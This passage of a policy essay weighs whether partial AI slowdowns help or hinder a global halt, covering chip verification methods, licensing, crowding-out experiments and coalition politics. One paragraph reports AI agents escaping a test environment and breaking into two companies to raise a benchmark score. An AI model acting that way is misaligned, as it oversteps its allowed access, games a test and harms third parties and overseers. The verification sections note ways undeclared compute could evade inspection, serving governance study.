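The MIRI draft would give inspectors permanent access to the chips, at least at first, to make coverage continuous. This could take many inspectors. According to a 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. If the United States and China each posted two inspectors at each, they would need 1,340 to 5,300 in total, not counting extra staff for night shifts. This range is only a rough guide, because many of those data centers hold no AI chips and companies have built others since.

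Recruiting them could be hard. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. It adds that the inspection protocols for chemical weapons have largely lasted since 1997, whereas protocols for AI would need constant revision. Counting chips and checking seals doesn't take a frontier engineer, so the pay gap may matter less than it seems, but someone has to understand what the chips are doing. A national regulator that had already trained such people would help with a later halt.

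### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector standing next to a chip can't see what it is computing. It might be running an existing model, which the MIRI draft allows, or training a new one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification that could tell the difference, each largely independent of the others. Three are technical:

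- security features inside the chips, which log what they do
- taps on the network that carries data between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw.

The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These could start with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

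One technical method is to re-run a sample of the work that a company declares. It combines several of the tools above:

1. During training, the company saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each snapshot and of the code and data. A fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if someone changes them.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
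3. A small cluster that both sides trust repeats the declared work for each chosen interval, starting from the snapshot at its beginning. The result should match the next snapshot.
4. The verifier adds up the compute for all the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done in that time, judging by their power use. A large gap suggests undeclared work.

The third step takes fairly little compute. If 5% of the intervals are false and the verifier re-runs 60 of them, the chance of picking at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. In a training run with 6,000 intervals, this means repeating only 1% of the work.

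The fourth step is harder, because a small error can hide a lot of computation. If the power readings leave 5% of the activity in a 100,000-chip data center unexplained, that is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. A company might also design its code or data to pass the re-run, and chips don't always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation. Baker and colleagues list tests for faked code and data among the problems researchers still have to solve.

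Work from 2026 suggests that these methods are still at an early stage:

- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from November, uses the electric current that a chip draws to check what its owner declared. The measurements come from a single Nvidia H200.
- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. It does not address hidden chips.
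- *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from June, proposes a complete system that companies could add to existing data centers. Its authors still wanted critics to look for flaws on paper before anyone attacked the system in a laboratory.

The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate of two to five years to develop tamper-resistant features inside chips, plus a year or more to fit them to existing chips.

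A set of checks is also only as good as its weakest check, because a cheater will look for that one. Re-running declared work perfectly would achieve little if a government could hide 1,000 chips in an undeclared building.

Even so, a halt does not have to wait for these methods. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch it off, and inspectors can confirm fairly easily that the chips are off. Better methods would let more chips keep doing permitted work, which would make a halt less expensive and probably make governments more willing to agree to it.

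### What three partial measures would supply

The table shows which of the six parts each of three measures can supply. The data center moratorium is the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. The licensing law also makes companies report the compute and sites they use. The compute cap is 10^26 FLOP.

| Part of a halt | Data center moratorium | Licensing with reporting | Compute cap | What remains after repeal |
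|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal definition of what is banned | Covers buildings and equipment, not AI systems | Yes, if it says which models need a licence and why the agency may refuse one | Yes, and a legislature can lower the number | The text, which another law can reuse |
| Register of chips | A list of sites without chip counts | Partial: the sites that licence holders use | Only if owners have to report their chips | Records that soon go out of date |
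| Inspectors | Some, with expertise in energy and water rather than AI | Yes, if the agency visits sites | Only if the regulator checks companies' own figures | Experienced people, if they stay in public service |
| Ways to check what chips are doing | None | Some, if the agency checks reports against the hardware | Some, if the regulator checks compute independently | Published designs and test results |
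| Control of chip supply | Exports only | None | None | Export powers under other laws |
| A body that decides | None; Congress decides when to end the moratorium | Yes, the licensing agency | Only if a regulator can change the cap | Very little |

The construction freeze would supply the fewest of the parts a halt needs, although it would probably slow AI development more than a licensing law that approved most applications. Adding one line to the bill to require the number and type of chips at each site would turn the Department of Energy's quarterly reports into a rough register. While the freeze lasted, a register would also be easier to compile because companies could not open new sites in the United States. The export ban would give officials practice at stopping shipments, but a halt also requires them to track the chips that do ship.

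Licensing could leave in place several of the parts a halt requires. It resembles the middle tier of the MIRI draft, in which inspectors approve each training run before it starts. A licensing agency would employ people who had read training plans and turned some of them down. Baker and colleagues note that most rules on AI pose the same verification problem, because a verifier first has to establish which models, data and code a company actually used. Tools that an agency built to enforce a modest safety condition could therefore help to enforce a ban.

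But this depends on the agency examining training. If it only tests finished models before release, as the US government does now, it learns a lot about models but almost nothing about chips. Because those tests are secret, nobody else could easily reuse even the definition of an unacceptable model.

A compute cap supplies the definition most directly, since the MIRI draft is itself a compute cap with a lower threshold. The lower threshold is much harder to enforce, though. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s about a month, and a site of that size draws around 100 megawatts. A regulator could enforce a cap at that level by watching a fairly small number of very large sites, without being able to find one with 1,000 chips. If Congress then cut the cap to 10^24 FLOP, the law would need few changes, but most of the inspection system would still have to be built.

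If companies report their own totals and nobody checks them, a cap can also provide almost nothing that a halt could use except a legal limit.

### What would survive repeal

A later government may repeal any of these measures. Repeal would immediately end the legal powers they grant, including inspectors' right of entry, and an agency left without a task would soon lose its budget.

A chip register lasts a little longer. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, a register without updates would cover at most half of them after one year and a quarter after two. The MIRI draft would have governments update theirs at least every 90 days. Inspectors keep their skills, but AI companies could hire them away for much higher pay. Published methods and test results survive best, because other governments can use them whatever the US government does.

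Governments can put some of what a halt requires in place without slowing AI development. Scher and colleagues list steps that were possible in 2025, including tracking chips, funding research on verification and setting up hotlines between the American and Chinese governments. The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that checks on exported chips would let governments test tools for later AI agreements while helping to enforce existing export controls.

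For someone who cares only about the parts, the best argument for backing a slowdown rather than paying for them directly is probably that a binding limit gives people a reason to use them. Companies have little reason to allow sensors in their data centers when nothing depends on the readings, and a method is hard to trust if no company has had a motive to cheat it. This argument supports limits that a regulator has to verify, but does little for a construction freeze, which officials can enforce by looking for visible building work.

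### Whether a rival would trust the tools

All of these tools would be national, and a rival may not trust checks that it did not help design. If an American company builds a monitoring feature into a chip, Chinese officials have good reason to worry about what else it does. Baker and colleagues specify that both sides would have to vet network taps before using them. The MIRI draft goes further and has the United States and China each run their own verification alongside the technical body. Koopmanschap and Barten, who think much of a control system is technically feasible, do not address how the two countries would verify each other's enforcement.

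Wilkinson and colleagues make the stronger claim that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. If so, Chinese companies could not hand over snapshots for a foreign team to re-run, however well the method had worked in the United States.

Some newer designs are meant to avoid this. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not need a processor that both sides trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and engineers could in principle build the equipment from ordinary components. That would leave fewer places to hide something, although the system still depends on guards and inspectors to make sure nobody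 rewires it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that such tools can make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

The objection also applies to some parts more than others. A definition in FLOP means the same in Beijing as in Washington. A register could carry over to an international halt if foreign inspectors could check a random sample of its entries. China would put much less trust in a US agency's assurance that an American company had kept to its licence, and the agency could not become the deciding body for an international halt. Its staff could still teach others how to inspect a data center without disrupting it. Each government in a halt would also have to stop its own companies, and it could do that with tools that no foreigner trusts.

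For the rest, the remedy is to involve the other side early, as American and Soviet scientists did when they set up seismic stations together in the 1980s. A US regulator could publish the designs of its monitoring devices and let Chinese engineers try to defeat them. It might be reluctant, because the designs would also help American companies cheat. But if it kept them secret, China would probably insist on starting again with new ones.

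## Public demand for a halt after a partial measure

A partial slowdown could lead voters to stop asking for a halt, and without that demand a chip register and a trained inspectorate won't lead to one. The slowdown may remove the harm that people can see. Many opponents of data centers object to the noise, the building sites and the electricity bills, and a construction freeze would deal with much of that while companies kept training models in their existing buildings. People may also assume the problem is under control, since few will read the rules closely enough to notice that an auditor has no power to stop a training run. And politicians who pass a law will campaign on it, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what it does. Protest against nuclear testing declined after the partial test ban of 1963, although the superpowers kept testing underground.

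### A model from trade policy

Economists have long argued about a similar question, whether trade deals between a few countries help or hinder global free trade. *A Political-Economic Analysis of Free-Trade Agreements* (Levy, 1997) models how they could hinder it. In the model, the median voter, whose side always has the majority, compares each proposed deal with what she already has. A deal with a similar country gives her more products to choose from and barely affects her wages. Once she has that deal, she may reject a global one that she would have accepted at the start, because it now has to be better than the partial deal.

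Levy also concluded that a partial deal can never increase support for the full one. Let U₀, Uₚ and U_f be the median voter's values for no deal, the partial deal and the full deal. For the partial deal to create a majority for the full one, she would have to reject the full deal at first (U_f < U₀) and accept it once the partial deal was in place (U_f > Uₚ). But then Uₚ < U₀, so the partial deal would make her worse off than no deal, and she would have voted against it.

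The same logic can be applied to AI with invented numbers. Suppose each voter's loss is w × (risk of catastrophe in percentage points) + (cost of the measure), where w is how much she cares about the risk. If w is spread evenly across voters from 0 to 1, the median voter's w is 0.5.

| | Risk as voters see it | Cost | Median voter's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Partial slowdown | 12% | 1 | 7 |
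| Global halt | 2% | 8 | 9 |

With no law in place, a voter prefers a halt if 20w > 2w + 8, or w > 0.44, which is true of 56% of voters. After the partial slowdown passes, she prefers a halt only if 12w + 1 > 2w + 8, or w > 0.7, so support falls to 30%.

Most of the drop in support for a halt depends on how much voters think the partial slowdown achieves. If they believed it reduced the risk only to 17%, support would be 53%, almost what it was before. If the slowdown does reduce the risk to 12%, the voters who no longer want a halt aren't making a mistake, because they have almost half of a halt's reduction in risk at an eighth of its cost. It would be worrying if voters believed the slowdown had reduced the risk to 12% when the risk was actually 19%.

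In *A political-economic analysis of free-trade agreements*, a comment on Levy's article, Liu found a problem with the production function Levy assumed and reworked the model with a different one. The voting argument above doesn't use a production function, so the problem doesn't affect it.

### How a first measure could increase demand

Levy's "never" holds only if the partial deal doesn't change how the voter sees the full deal. People who expect a first measure to build momentum are in effect assuming that it does.

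The simplest way for her view to change is for a halt to seem less costly. Before any slowdown, voters have only forecasts of what a halt would do to the economy, many of them from companies that oppose one. If a year of partial limits passes without a crash, voters may decide that the forecasts were exaggerated. In the example, the perceived cost of a halt would have to fall from 8 to about 5.4 just to bring support back to 56%. If it fell to 4, support would reach 70%. A partial slowdown that coincided with a recession could have the opposite effect and end talk of a halt for years.

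A first measure could also make limits on AI seem normal and give their supporters practice. Campaigners who have passed one law have donors and volunteers, as well as legislators who have already voted for limits. There is some evidence of this normalisation in the United States. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office, reproduces a February 2026 statement in which he wrote that people had called his moratorium idea "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier but no longer did. Sanders is not a neutral judge, but more than 200 advocacy groups had asked Congress for a moratorium in December, and Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, which opposes moratoria from the left, counted at least twelve states with their own proposals. Maine's passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it.

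But all of this happened before any state had a moratorium in force. It suggests that proposing a measure can make the idea more respectable, but it provides little evidence about the effect of passing one.

Trade economists have a version of the momentum argument, in which partial liberalisation changes the politics so that global liberalisation becomes easier. *Preferential Trade Agreement Policies for Development*, a handbook, calls this the "juggernaut". According to Bown and Tovar (2016), studies of the United States and the European Union found that partial deals hindered general tariff cuts, while a study of ten Latin American countries found that they helped. Since real trade deals have had both effects, Levy's "never" is too strong as a description of them, and there isn't much reason to expect a single answer for AI either.

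### Experiments on crowding out

Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether a small climate policy reduces public support for a large one, an effect known as crowding out.

The most thorough set of experiments is by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019). They paired a large policy, a carbon tax of $40 per ton, with a small one, enrolling households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The small policy was a "nudge", which steers people without forbidding or taxing anything. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the early studies, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In the later studies, everyone considered both policies, but the order varied. Anyone offered the nudge could also choose the tax, so the nudge did not have to reduce support for the tax.

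| Study | People compared | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 201 | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 1B, tax described briefly | 401 | 72% | 63% | No |
| 1B, costs of the tax spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% | No |
| 2, green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| 2, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% | No |
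| 3A | 409 | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| 3B, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| 4 | 379 | 70% | 60% | No |

Every comparison except the one with the retirement nudge showed a drop of about 8 to 19 percentage points. Several of these drops could be due to chance on their own, but the pooled effect is clear (0.30 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The drop also appeared among people with expertise. The graduates in Study 3B came from a public policy school, and just over half said they had held a job in which they influenced policy.

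The retirement nudge, a useful control, left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people weren't simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. They seem to drop the expensive policy when a cheap one offers hope of progress on the same problem.

Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86% in Study 3A. In Study 4, the crowding out disappeared when the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the tax went back up to 72%, and support for the nudge hardly moved (79%, against 82% without the warning). Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked about as well. If AI is similar, advocates can openly ask for a halt and admit that a licensing law falls far short of one without losing many supporters for the law.

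Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, studied people who had already acted, which is closer to the situation after a partial measure passes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government ran a campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed roughly 12,000 people and gave half of them a checklist to mark what they had done to save energy. The others read either a description of the campaign with no checklist or nothing about it (Scientific American, *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*). The people with the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Including follow-up experiments, the research covered more than 14,000 people.

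The effect was larger for people who had done more. They came to see individual action as more important than regulation, and energy as a less important issue. Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) adds two findings that are hard to reconcile. A checklist with a single, very easy action did not change support for the tax, which makes sense if people need to feel they have made progress. But ticking a box to say recycling is important reduced support by 15 percent, most of all among those who cared most about the environment. Werfel warned against applying any of these findings to committed activists.

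Crowding out does not always happen. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) reports it again, among people in the agricultural sector, but climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy* notes that researchers have also documented cases in which individual action increased support for government policy. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed the evidence on how to avoid crowding out and recommended, among other things, presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. This advice is easy to follow, and it would mean calling a partial slowdown a first step in the text of the law as well as in speeches.

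### How much of this applies to AI

These experiments are about climate policy and took participants a few minutes, and their answers didn't affect their electricity bills. Participants in Hagmann and colleagues' studies also reacted only to the option of a nudge, whereas a partial slowdown might be in force for years, with news coverage, elections and accidents during that time. The percentages therefore don't apply to AI slowdowns, but the pattern might, and it leads to different predictions for different measures.

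The nudge crowded out the tax because it was painless and seemed to work. The closest equivalent in AI policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which costs voters nothing, has a reassuring name and limits no training run. A compute cap or a construction freeze is much more like the tax, because people would notice its costs and be less likely to see it as an easy alternative to a halt. On this evidence, the measures that restrict AI least could reduce demand for a halt the most, relative to what they achieve.

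The retirement nudge also suggests that a partial measure should crowd out support for a halt only among people who think both address the same problem. Someone who joined the campaign because of electricity bills may well be satisfied by a rule about data center cooling and leave, but someone who wants a halt to prevent human extinction may not be.

Researchers could easily test this directly by telling half of a sample that Congress has passed a licensing law, telling the other half nothing, and asking everyone whether they support an international halt. They would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 50% to 40%. A third group could read an honest account of what the law leaves out. An advocacy group could pay for the study before deciding which bill to back.

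### Whether the coalition would stop at a domestic win

The sharpest dispute about AI began with Anton Leicht's essay *Press Play To Continue*, published the week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their data center bill. Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, opposes a pause in general. He also argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose one, because of what would happen to their demands in Congress.

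Leicht thinks a pause could pass only with the votes of a very mixed coalition, including people worried about jobs, the environment, the wealth of technology companies and human extinction. Most of the other groups have bigger lobbies than the people worried about extinction. When legislators bargain over details, the extinction group would therefore lose the provisions that only it cares about, such as limits on what companies develop internally. The most important of these provisions is an international treaty, which would also take the longest. Once there is a majority for a domestic moratorium and primaries are approaching, he expects politicians to settle for the moratorium and promise to deal with the treaty later.

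This is very close to Levy's model, in which a partial deal blocks the full one when it gives especially large gains to voters whose support is essential. In a hypothetical Senate, 60 members back a moratorium, 25 of them because of electricity bills and local opposition. The moratorium gives those 25 what they wanted. If they then lose interest, only 35 members remain to support a treaty, which needs 67 votes.

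A supporter of a pause answered Leicht point by point, objecting mainly that Leicht assumes the politics of AI will stay roughly as they are, although polling by Blue Rose Research had shown AI rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue. The supporter argues that a pause is such a large demand that it will probably succeed only if the public and the government come to believe that AI could replace humanity, and that people who believe this will also want an international agreement. Leicht's scenario requires safety advocates to have enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to affect its terms, which the supporter considers unlikely. The supporter also predicts that the national security establishment would resist a purely American pause, so a president would either veto it or use it to open negotiations.

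Leicht doubted that prediction. He replied that it would come true only if security officials were strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years of negotiation, but not strong or interested enough to block it entirely. He also thinks it is quite normal for a small group to help make a movement popular without being able to steer it.

Both sides are partly right about the bill as it stands. It contains an export ban, which Leicht thought might not survive bargaining, but no duty to negotiate a treaty, the omission that worried him most. His prediction about what legislators do after a win remains untested because they haven't had one. Still, his account requires less of politicians than the other does, since they only have to do what is convenient before an election. The reply may well be correct that a public convinced of the danger would keep pushing, but then the outcome depends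 on why people support the first measure. A coalition that grows by taking up complaints about electricity prices is not obviously becoming more convinced of the extinction risk.

*Why not take the AI fight to the ground* does not consider a data center moratorium good policy, but would tolerate parts of one if it strengthened the bloc opposed to AI and gave people who share the essay's concerns a stake in it.

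### Whether moderates benefit

People often defend an extreme proposal by saying that it makes milder ones look reasonable, which researchers call a radical flank effect. Leicht argues that this can't work for the moratorium because there are no moderates who want a gentler version of it. Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours, and Leicht expects others to condemn it just to prove that their own AI bills aren't hostile to technology. He adds that a watered-down pause might include the rhetoric about jobs but not address catastrophic risk at all, whereas a weaker climate law still cuts some emissions.

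Experiments mostly find that radical flanks help moderates, but under conditions that AI policy may not meet. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda did not have this effect. Introducing a bill in Congress is a very conventional tactic, so even a very radical bill might not increase support for moderates.

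In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests. In their first experiment, with 485 participants, a radical flank increased support for the moderates. In the second, with 455, it reduced support for the radicals but did not increase support for the moderates. Surveys of 1,415 people found a pattern similar to that of the first experiment when the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway for a week in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. Radical groups themselves tend to lose support. In six experiments by Willer, Feinberg and a colleague, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the movement behind it.

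These studies examine whether demanding a large measure helps a smaller one to pass, whereas the studies on crowding out look at what happens to the larger demand afterwards. Both effects could occur in turn if a campaign for a halt helped to pass a licensing law and the law then weakened the campaign.

Leicht's claim about moderates has also held up poorly. The AI company employees who signed the statement on pacing, the centrist Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the sponsors of three state AI laws now look like a moderate wing. It is unclear whether the moratorium bill helped create it, since the signatories had their own reasons.

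### The risk of becoming partisan

Some people who want a treaty against superintelligence oppose the data center bill because they fear it will tie their cause to one party. They think the public hears "data center moratorium" as an environmental demand from the left, whatever the sponsors say about extinction, and that opponents can then dismiss later proposals, including better ones, as more of the same. They point to the backlash against progressive politics in the technology industry around 2024, which still influences AI policy. The best outcome for them would be for the bill to start a conversation about pausing and then fail.

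The sponsors' messages are mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill as a way "to ensure the safety of humanity", and the bill's findings open with warnings about job losses and extinction. But in an exchange published by Asterisk, a writer critical of the bill replied that Sanders's public statement leads with electricity costs, the environment and jobs, and that this was the more revealing choice.

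All nine House co-sponsors reported in June were Democrats, which supports the worry. But the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns soon after they introduced the bill. Leicht doesn't find this reassuring, because earlier ideas that united Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, attracted few votes from the middle. A halt needs support that lasts through several changes of government, so a partial measure that wins a 51% majority from one party could hurt the prospects of a halt more than one that wins no support.

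### Public opinion and the July escape

In a June 2025 poll that Sanders's office cites, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. That result doesn't show how many of them want a halt. A concerned person can want better testing, slower development or a ban, and a partial slowdown would satisfy only some of these people. The Blue Rose result has the same limitation, since an issue can become more important to voters without their agreeing on what to do about it. To detect crowding out, pollsters would have to ask separately about regulating, slowing and banning AI, and repeat the questions after a law passed.

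A halt would also affect voters' savings. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares. The perceived cost of a halt may therefore be rising along with the perceived risk of AI.

Events can change public demand for a halt faster than laws do. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The employees' statement on pacing came a week later. One signatory, OpenAI's Leo Gao, went well beyond its text, writing that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

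The timing suggests that the escape mattered, but demand had been growing before it. In April, Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and in June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The clearest reaction in July also came from inside the industry. The introduction to ChinaTalk's interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, describes AI as politically far more prominent than six months earlier, and lists escaped models alongside data center protests and newly released open models. With so much happening at once, nobody can say how much the escape changed the public mood.

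After the incident, people asked for different measures. The employees wanted tools for pacing. The AI researcher David Krueger, who wrote that OpenAI had failed to notice the escape for days, demanded that the company show that the AI had not left a copy of itself running on someone else's computer. In September, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence, while the White House signed its voluntary accord with the companies. The same incident can therefore increase demand for almost any measure, and a government that already has a partial measure can offer to improve it. An accident under weak rules might discredit them and strengthen the case for a halt, as many advocates hope, but it could equally lead only to a slightly better audit.

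A partial measure can also affect whether the public hears about the next accident. People learned of the July escape because OpenAI disclosed it. If companies' reports to the US task force's planned warning system stay confidential, officials will know more about the danger while voters know less. Requiring the government to publish the reports after a short delay would have little downside and would let voters judge whether the partial measure is enough.

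## Companies and governments with a stake in regulated development

Even if voters still want a halt after a partial measure passes, the measure will have given some companies and agencies a reason to resist one. Political scientists call this policy feedback. A law changes who has money, jobs and expertise, and those people then help shape the next law. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) describes feedback through resources and incentives, and feedback through information, which changes how people see a problem. The drop in support for a carbon tax once people could choose a nudge instead resembles feedback through information. The usual example of feedback through resources is Social Security, the US pension system, which gave older Americans an income and a reason to organise. They have resisted most attempts to cut it.

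A licensing law could make a halt both easier and harder to achieve. Officials could learn from it how to stop a training run, but it could also create a group of companies with a reason to oppose a halt, because their licences would be worthless if all training stopped.

### How supervision could become permanent

The argument that a partial slowdown becomes a substitute for a halt goes roughly like this:

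1. Licensed companies gain legitimacy, because they can say that the government has checked their models. The cost of getting a licence also keeps smaller competitors out.
2. The government sees new models early and comes to rely on them for intelligence and defence.
3. The licensing agency justifies its budget by the applications it handles, and without frontier development it would have none.
4. Companies keep investing, savers own their shares and the treasury taxes their profits, so stopping costs more every year.
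5. When someone proposes a halt, most of the people with money or expertise have a reason to oppose it.

The result is managed acceleration. Nobody involved has to be corrupt, or even to doubt that AI is dangerous.

Part of this argument is about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which supported regulation, warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies and that regulators who depended on industry for expertise might come to favour it.

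### What the companies have gained

So far, the US arrangements have given companies little worth defending. When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that when the criteria are secret, a president could hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's. Such permission isn't worth much to a company because officials can withdraw it without giving a reason.

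A better law, with published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal, would give companies more to protect, because they could invest in meeting the rules and would then want to keep them. Some companies might welcome such a law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which calls the June shutdown of Anthropic's models arbitrary, notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Anyone drafting a licensing law faces a tradeoff, because the fair procedures that make a licensing agency more useful to a later halt also give licence holders more reason to want licensing to continue.

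### What the government has gained

The evidence for the government's growing stake is stronger. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic, which was not among them, had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the department had declared it a supply chain risk. But the National Security Agency, part of the same department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic sent it six engineers, according to press reports cited in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). This suggests the agency can't easily replace Anthropic.

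Relying on today's models isn't necessarily a reason to oppose a halt. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the agency could keep running Mythos. The agency would not get a successor, but neither would China if the inspections worked.

Military use of AI also makes inspection harder in practice. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that states may have large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centers and may not let anyone track them. So as more AI moves onto classified systems, there may be more sites that foreign inspectors would need to see but could not enter.

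### What regulators answer for

The United States does not yet have a statutory licensing agency for frontier AI, and regulators in other industries have behaved differently from one another. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have long accused it of approving too little, too slowly. An agency has reason to refuse applications if it expects to be blamed for accidents, and to approve them if it expects to be blamed for delays.

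In 2026, the US government looked more like an agency worried about delays. Anthropic's two models were unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI got permission to release GPT-5.6 broadly 12 days after its limited launch. These are only two cases, but neither ended in a lasting refusal. The vice president presented the White House Accord as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

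### The rising cost of stopping

The Information estimated that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026, a figure that Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) cite in *Who Can Say No?*. In November, Fortune reported that Anthropic's securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this capital is a bet on speed and will prevent the companies from slowing down.

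The cost of stopping is the value that data centers and shares would lose if more capable models never came, not the money already spent. In an invented example, a country has AI data centers worth $1 trillion, and half of that value depends on better models. A halt today would cost investors $500 billion. If the value of the data centers grows by 40% a year, a halt in three years would cost about $1.4 trillion. If the country instead freezes construction and upgrades, and the equipment loses a fifth of its original value each year, a halt in three years would cost $200 billion. A shortage could keep the old equipment valuable for longer, so the cost might fall less than this. In this example, a construction freeze makes a later halt much less costly than a licensing law that lets building continue, even though the freeze would put in place few of the measures a halt needs.

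Long contracts for computing power also give either AI companies or their suppliers a strong reason to lobby against a halt. If a halt cancels a company's obligations, its suppliers lose the income, and if it doesn't, the company has to pay for computing power it can't fully use.

Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and AI companies' influence as reversible, and thinks each makes the other worse. But both can grow without a partial slowdown, and companies made most of these commitments when hardly any binding rules existed. A partial slowdown is responsible only for what it adds, for instance by reassuring investors that the government has the risks under control. Military demand and investment would probably have grown anyway, which is a serious weakness in the argument that partial slowdowns substitute for a global halt.

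### The precedent from climate policy

The opposite argument, that mild measures prepare the way for strict ones, comes from research on climate policy. In 2015 Jonas Meckling and colleagues studied 54 countries and smaller jurisdictions that had put a price on carbon emissions by 2013. About two-thirds had first supported renewable energy, by guaranteeing producers a price, requiring utilities to buy a minimum share, or both. This support created wind and solar companies that then became allies in penalising polluters, a pattern the study described as "carrots buy sticks" (Hulac, *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, 2015). Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that climate policy at first threatens powerful industries and has no strong interest groups behind it, so early measures should mainly build new groups and convert existing ones.

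Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, developed this into a theory of policy sequencing, which they published in a journal as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). A barrier prevents strict policy, a milder policy removes it, and a stricter policy can then pass. They describe four barriers, with examples from Germany and California:

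- Cost. Solar power in Germany needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. A protected market let producers learn, and renewables became almost as cheap as fossil power.
- Opposing interests. Germany exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of its electricity, from some or all of the surcharge that paid for renewables. In California, renewable energy companies and utilities helped to defend the state's climate law against a ballot measure in 2010.
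- Weak institutions. In 2002 Germany moved responsibility for renewable energy from the economics ministry, which had mainly promoted established industries, to the environment ministry, which then built up expertise.
- Free riding by other jurisdictions. California linked its emissions market with Quebec's.

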